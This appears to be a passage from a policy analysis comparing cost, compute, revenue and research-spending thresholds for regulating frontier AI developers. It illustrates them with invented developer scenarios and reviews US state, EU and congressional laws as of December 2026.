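They recommend notifying the regulator at the last of these stages, with evidence including the planned chips, their expected speed, and the shortest and longest likely durations. That is a sensible time for a notice, but too late to start protecting the model against theft. If the law counts all development costs, the developer will have spent much of the money by then, so only the remaining costs need a forecast.

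A forecast is more useful as a range than as a single figure. If the invented developer expected to need between 32 million and 48 million chip-hours, its final run would cost $96 million to $144 million at market rent. A law could apply the duties whenever the upper figure exceeded the threshold. Some developers would then prepare safeguards that the law turned out not to require, but a large model would not lack safeguards because its developer's forecast was too low.

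The European Commission's guidelines require developers to keep checking their compute in case their forecasts are wrong. Developers estimate their compute before the main run and notify the Commission within two weeks if they expect to reach the threshold. If they don't expect to reach it, they have to monitor their compute throughout the model's life and notify the Commission once they know that the model has reached or will reach the threshold. If a developer fails to notify the Commission, the Commission can classify the model on its own initiative and may fine the developer.

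Under a similar rule for cost, the hypothetical developer would pass $100 million after 33.3 million chip-hours, about 99 days into a 143-day run on 14,000 chips. Its two-week period would start earlier if it had already decided to extend the run.

The FRONTIER Act avoids forecasts by using past spending, but its duties can therefore take effect late. Suppose that, after the Act's first year, a developer's spending passes $1 billion on March 15 and it starts a 100-day training run the same day. It becomes a large developer on April 1 and has 90 days, until June 30, to publish a safety framework. The run ends on June 23, a week before the framework is due.

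A regulator would need dated copies of each forecast to tell an honest mistake from a self-serving one. Chip reservations are also useful, because developers plan large runs months ahead and set hardware aside for them. A developer that forecast 32 million chip-hours but reserved 48 million would have to show why it needed so much spare capacity. One low forecast proves little, but a regulator should look more closely at a developer whose last four forecasts were all just under the threshold.

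No regulator has had to decide what makes a cost "reasonably assessed" under SB 1047 or the original RAISE Act, because neither cost test took effect. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) explains that a new state office can issue regulations under the amended law, but the office has no reason to define a reasonable estimate of development cost because the law uses a revenue test.

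The Commission's 30% margin for compute is the closest official guidance. The Commission has been able to impose fines since August 2026, but its AI Office has relied mainly on technical discussions with companies, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*. The office expects to use its formal powers when those discussions are not enough. Discussions are a practical way to agree on a method before training starts, but if they stay private, other developers will not learn which estimates the regulator accepted.

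## Choosing between cost, compute, revenue and research spending

A legislature could settle all these questions in the wording of a cost test, but it should first ask whether it needs one. Lawmakers have used development cost as a proxy for a model's capability and for its developer's resources. Compute is a simpler proxy for capability, and revenue or company-wide research spending is a simpler proxy for resources. A cost test for single models is useful mainly as a backup, to catch models that cost a lot to develop but used relatively little compute.

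The table compares the four measures. The ratings are judgements, and each assumes a carefully drafted law.

| Test | Development cost of one model | Training compute | Revenue | Company-wide research spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Link to capability and risk | Moderate | Moderate, but weak for distilled models | Weak | Moderate for the company, weak for any one model |
| Clarity of definition | Poor | Fair | Good | Fair |
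| Existing audited records | None | None, though job logs exist | Yes | Partial |
| Availability before release | Forecast | Forecast, with fewer unknowns | Yes, for the previous year | Yes, for past years |
| Resistance to avoidance | Poor | Fair | Good if affiliates count | Fair |
| Treatment of small firms | Can cover a startup that spends heavily | Ignores the developer's size | Exempts firms with few sales, however rich | Exempts nearly all of them |

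### Compute without prices

A count of operations doesn't depend on whether a developer owns or rents its chips, or on useful lives, rental prices or exchange rates. The main remaining choice is which activities to count. The invented developer's final run took 1.4×10^26 operations. All its development computing took about 3.5×10^26, or 2.5 times as many, if the other jobs ran at the same speed. By comparison, the developer's cost totals differed by a factor of about 46, even without the purchase of the cluster.

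Both compute figures are above 10^26, so the choice between them makes no difference to this developer. A developer that used half as much compute at every stage would have a final run of 0.7×10^26 and a total of 1.7×10^26, and the law would cover it only if experiments and post-training counted toward the threshold.

Ball and Ramakrishnan expect such disputes to become harder. They ask whether the count should include all the compute used to run a model that keeps learning after its release. They also imagine a developer using a covered model to discover a more efficient design, then training a powerful successor with too little compute to reach the threshold. Lawmakers would have to decide whether the successor is covered because its predecessor was. A cost test would raise the same two questions and would also require prices for the compute.

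Training compute is also an imperfect guide to capability. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which reasons at length before answering, and a much smaller version called o1-mini. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that o1-mini outperformed many leading models at coding but was almost certainly too small to meet SB 1047's threshold. Reasoning models also perform better when they use more compute for each answer, and neither training compute nor development cost includes that compute.

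More efficient designs further weaken the link between compute and capability. In *Beyond FLOPs*, Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn cite Griffin, a Google DeepMind design that performed about as well as standard ones after training on less than a sixth as much data. They also worry that a developer might stop training just below a compute threshold and release a more error-prone model than it would have otherwise. A cost threshold creates the same incentive. When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, he objected that a small, specialised model can be as dangerous as a large one. His objection applies to compute and cost thresholds alike, since such a model is usually cheap too.

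One response is to define the models by what they can do. Maldonado, in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, wants Congress to have a federal AI centre develop a definition based on dangerous capabilities and update it regularly. This would be the most direct measure of risk, but Ball and Ramakrishnan see a serious problem, which is that developers have a reason not to look for dangerous properties if finding one would bring new duties. Researchers also disagree about which properties are dangerous and how to measure them. For now, compute is the better first filter, provided a regulator can also cover dangerous models below the threshold.

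### Revenue and the developer with few sales

Revenue is the easiest of the four to verify. A company's auditors already examine it, and California's test uses the combined revenue of the developer and its affiliates, so nobody has to work out which sales came from AI.

Measuring revenue still requires some judgement. Suppose customers pay a cloud provider $600 million for access to a developer's model, and the provider keeps $120 million. Under accounting rules, the developer could have to report either $600 million or $480 million, depending on who controls the service before it reaches the customer. Those figures fall on opposite sides of a $500 million threshold. But the company has to settle that question for its investors anyway, and it is unlikely to turn customers away just to avoid a safety law.

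A revenue test can miss a developer that builds a powerful model before it sells much. If the invented developer earned $8 for each of the 35 million chip-hours it used to serve customers, its revenue would be $280 million. It would have bought $1 billion of chips and trained a model above 10^26 operations without becoming a "large" developer under the Californian test. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn quote the finding in California's law that models from smaller companies may also pose significant catastrophic risk and that "additional legislation may be needed".

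A test based on the previous calendar year also reacts slowly. If the invented developer's revenue rose to $900 million in 2027, the company would not count as a large developer until January 2028, and it could release several models before then.

The level of the threshold matters as much as the choice of measure. Appenzeller and Perault favour revenue tests but concede that a low threshold, such as the $5 million in a Colorado proposal, would still catch startups. They are more positive about a Texas proposal set at $100 billion. Anthropic's revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 comes to $68 billion a year, so the Texas threshold would exempt one of the leading developers. Appenzeller and Perault's firm, Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), invests in AI startups and would benefit from rules that exempt them.

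### Models that several companies train

Appenzeller and Perault object to cost tests mainly because models increasingly have more than one maker. They contrast models with large buildings, whose construction costs are fairly easy to measure and assign to the responsible developer. With a model, one company may pay for pre-training, another for fine-tuning on examples and a third for reinforcement learning. A developer can also merge parts of several existing models, or have one model choose the best answer from several others. They ask how a startup that combines two companies' models could find out what those models cost to train.

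Their interest in the outcome doesn't make the argument wrong. For example, their estimate that up to 90% of a model's true cost comes before the final training run is close to Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI's research computing in 2024.

Companies seldom give each other valuable work for free, and Casper and colleagues call the costs of bought services "unambiguous and auditable". A startup can therefore add up its own spending and its invoices without asking its suppliers for their accounts.

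If three companies build a model in turn, any invoice between them shows the price of the work, which may be very different from what the work cost.

| Company | Pays for earlier work | Spends on its own training | Its total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: pre-training | $0 | $70 million | $70 million |
| B: fine-tuning | $30 million | $15 million | $45 million |
| C: reinforcement learning | $50 million | $25 million | $75 million |

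The training cost $110 million altogether, but no company's total reaches $100 million. Company A can charge Company B only $30 million because A sells the same weights to other customers. Every payment has an invoice, and an auditor could confirm all three totals.

The totals correctly measure each company's resources, but $75 million understates the final model's capability. The gap would be wider if company A had released its weights for free. The a16z argument is therefore strong against using cost as a proxy for capability, but much weaker against using it to identify rich developers.

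A compute test has the same difficulty, since company C needs to know how many operations A and B used. C can at least estimate A's figure if A publishes the model's size and the amount of training data. There is no similar formula for A's salaries, failed runs or discounts on chips.

### Company-wide research spending

Adding up all of a company's AI research removes the need to divide costs among its models, but other divisions remain.

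| Question | Test for one model | Company-wide test |
|---|---|---|
| Which model was an experiment for? | Must answer | Not needed |
| How much time did shared staff spend on each model? | Must answer if pay counts | Not needed |
| How much of an in-house teacher's cost belongs to the student? | Must answer | Not needed, but an old teacher may fall outside the period |
| How much of a cluster served customers? | Must answer | Must answer |
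| Which research was for broadly capable AI? | Rarely matters | Must answer |
| Does the law count cash, expenses or assets? | Must answer | Must answer |

Separating AI research from other research is much harder for a company with many businesses than for one that does little besides AI. Suppose an online retailer spends $700 million on a team that builds general-purpose models and $2 billion on a laboratory whose staff and chips work on product recommendations, warehouse robots and the same models. If the models take up 20% of the laboratory's chip-hours and 10% of its staff, the retailer's total is $1.1 billion when it divides the laboratory's cost by chip-hours and $900 million when it divides by headcount. Under the "predominantly attributable" wording in Ball's draft statute, none of the laboratory's cost would count and the total would be $700 million.

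Whether the retailer exceeds a $1 billion threshold depends on the allocation key. The largest technology companies probably spend so much on AI that any reasonable key would put them above the threshold, even though their accounts don't report AI spending separately.

Ball and Ramakrishnan claim that legislators would need to update a company-wide threshold much less often than a threshold for models, because the leading companies and their spending change more slowly than the technology. The claim is more convincing for the list of companies than for their spending. Anthropic's computing bill was $433 million in all of 2023 and almost $10 billion in a single quarter of 2026. That growth probably carried Anthropic past a $1 billion research threshold, but it did not make the threshold outdated, because Anthropic is the kind of company it is meant to cover. The threshold would become outdated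 if many low-risk companies also crossed it, and Ball and Ramakrishnan counted only five to ten American companies at the frontier in 2025. By contrast, Epoch AI projects that the number of notable models above 10^26 operations will rise from one in early 2025 to about 30 by the start of 2027.

They also argue that some of the worst risks don't come from any single model. A company might let a foreign government steal an important training method, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. Dozens of small models working together might be more dangerous than one large model, even if each was cheap to train. Duties that apply to a whole company can cover all of these cases.

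A company could try to stay below the threshold by spreading its research across several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that other areas of law already deal with this problem. Courts can sometimes disregard the legal separation between a company and its owner, labour law can treat related companies as one employer, and banking regulators look at who controls whom. They add that so few companies work at the frontier that an attempt would be obvious. These methods suit subsidiaries better than independent suppliers. A developer that buys finished research from an unrelated company still has an invoice showing the price, but that price may again be less than the research cost.

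They accept the more serious objection that, if dangerous capabilities become cheap, a company well below the threshold could build a model that helps someone make a biological weapon. They think company-wide rules would still be necessary then but might not be enough, and they admit they have no very good answer for the smaller developers. A compute threshold would also miss such models once building them took fewer operations than the threshold.

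### Either threshold or both

Legislators can combine measures, and whether they join them with "and" or "or" has a large effect. Casper and colleagues' sixth principle is that cost and compute should be separate triggers, so that a model is covered if it passes either one. SB 1047 covered a model only if it passed both.

Their main reason is that a developer can lower one measure by raising the other, for example by replacing machine-generated data with human writing. The table applies thresholds of 10^26 operations and $100 million to four invented projects. The projects' costs include data, which SB 1047's cost test left out.

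| Project | Operations | Cost | Law requires either | Law requires both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large run with mixed data | 2×10^26 | $200 million | Covered | Covered |
| Mostly machine-generated data | 1.5×10^26 | $80 million | Covered | Exempt |
| Mostly human-written data | 0.6×10^26 | $130 million | Covered | Exempt |
| Small model | 0.3×10^26 | $40 million | Exempt | Exempt |

If a law applies only when two thresholds are both met, a developer can avoid it by keeping one figure low. If meeting either threshold is enough, the developer has to keep both figures low, which is much harder to do without building a less capable model.

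Separate triggers also protect against mistakes and fraud. If a developer understates its cost by assuming its chips will last ten years, the compute count is unaffected. If the compute count is too low, invoices for bought services can still show that the developer reached the cost threshold.

The disadvantage of separate triggers is that they don't exempt small firms. SB 1047's cost test was meant to exempt startups that passed 10^26 operations at low cost, but the sixth principle would cover those startups. A legislature could compensate by raising both thresholds, or exempt small companies with a revenue test. Casper and colleagues take no position on how high thresholds should be or what duties they should trigger.

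The choice also determines which developers have to calculate their costs. If meeting either threshold is enough, a developer above the compute threshold can skip the calculation, and only those below it need one. If the law requires both, every developer above the compute threshold has a reason to calculate its cost and to argue for the lowest figure.

### The law in December 2026

None of the main laws on advanced models now uses development cost as a threshold. The table includes the two federal proposals.

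| Law or proposal | Compute test | Test in money | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Above 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million for heavier duties | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, amended RAISE Act | Above 10^26 | Same as California | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Above 10^26 | Same as California | Mostly takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| EU, AI Act | Above 10^25, as a presumption | None; training cost is one factor | In force |
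| Great American AI Act | Above 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million | Discussion draft, June 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act | Above 10^26 | Both revenue and AI spending, over 36 months | In a House committee as of September 2026 |

California's definition of a frontier model may change, because the state's Department of Technology has to assess by January 1, 2027 whether it still reflects the technology.

Illinois also uses the revenue test to determine which developers need independent audits. Large developers there must be audited every year, which neither California nor New York requires, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) identifies the state's emergency management agency as the act's administrator. Wilson Sonsini, another law firm, notes that the requirements for audits and safety frameworks start later than the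 rest of the act.

The documented reason for New York's switch from compute cost to revenue is consistency with California. Morrison Foerster says the amendment brings the two laws closer together and may make compliance easier for developers that operate in several states. Maldonado likewise reports that New York replaced its $100 million test and its distillation clause with California's language. Neither says that the cost test, which never took effect, had proved unworkable. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn say that an Arizona bill, HB 4098, has the same compute, cost and distillation tests as the original New York law.

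The EU's threshold is more flexible than the American ones. A developer whose model was trained with more than 10^25 operations can argue that it is less capable than the most advanced models, and the European Commission can extend the rules to a model below the threshold if its capabilities create similar risks. The Commission can also change the threshold without a new act of parliament.

The financial test proposed in Congress changed within two months. The Great American AI Act is still only a draft, which its sponsors published for comment on June 4, according to Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026). It would put binding requirements on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and freeze state AI laws for three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive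 Discussion Draft* (2026). In July, its sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act, which Baeza Garcia's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026) describes as a stand-alone bill drawn from the broader draft.

The new bill lowered the revenue figure for large developers to $50 million and added the $1 billion spending test. In a statement published by Rep. Jay Obernolte, Rep. Scott Franklin said that tying coverage to substantial research investment would spare smaller innovators. A developer must meet both tests, so the bill would cover the hypothetical developer, which has $280 million in yearly revenue, only if its spending reached $1 billion. A laboratory that had spent $5 billion but had no revenue would not count as a large developer.
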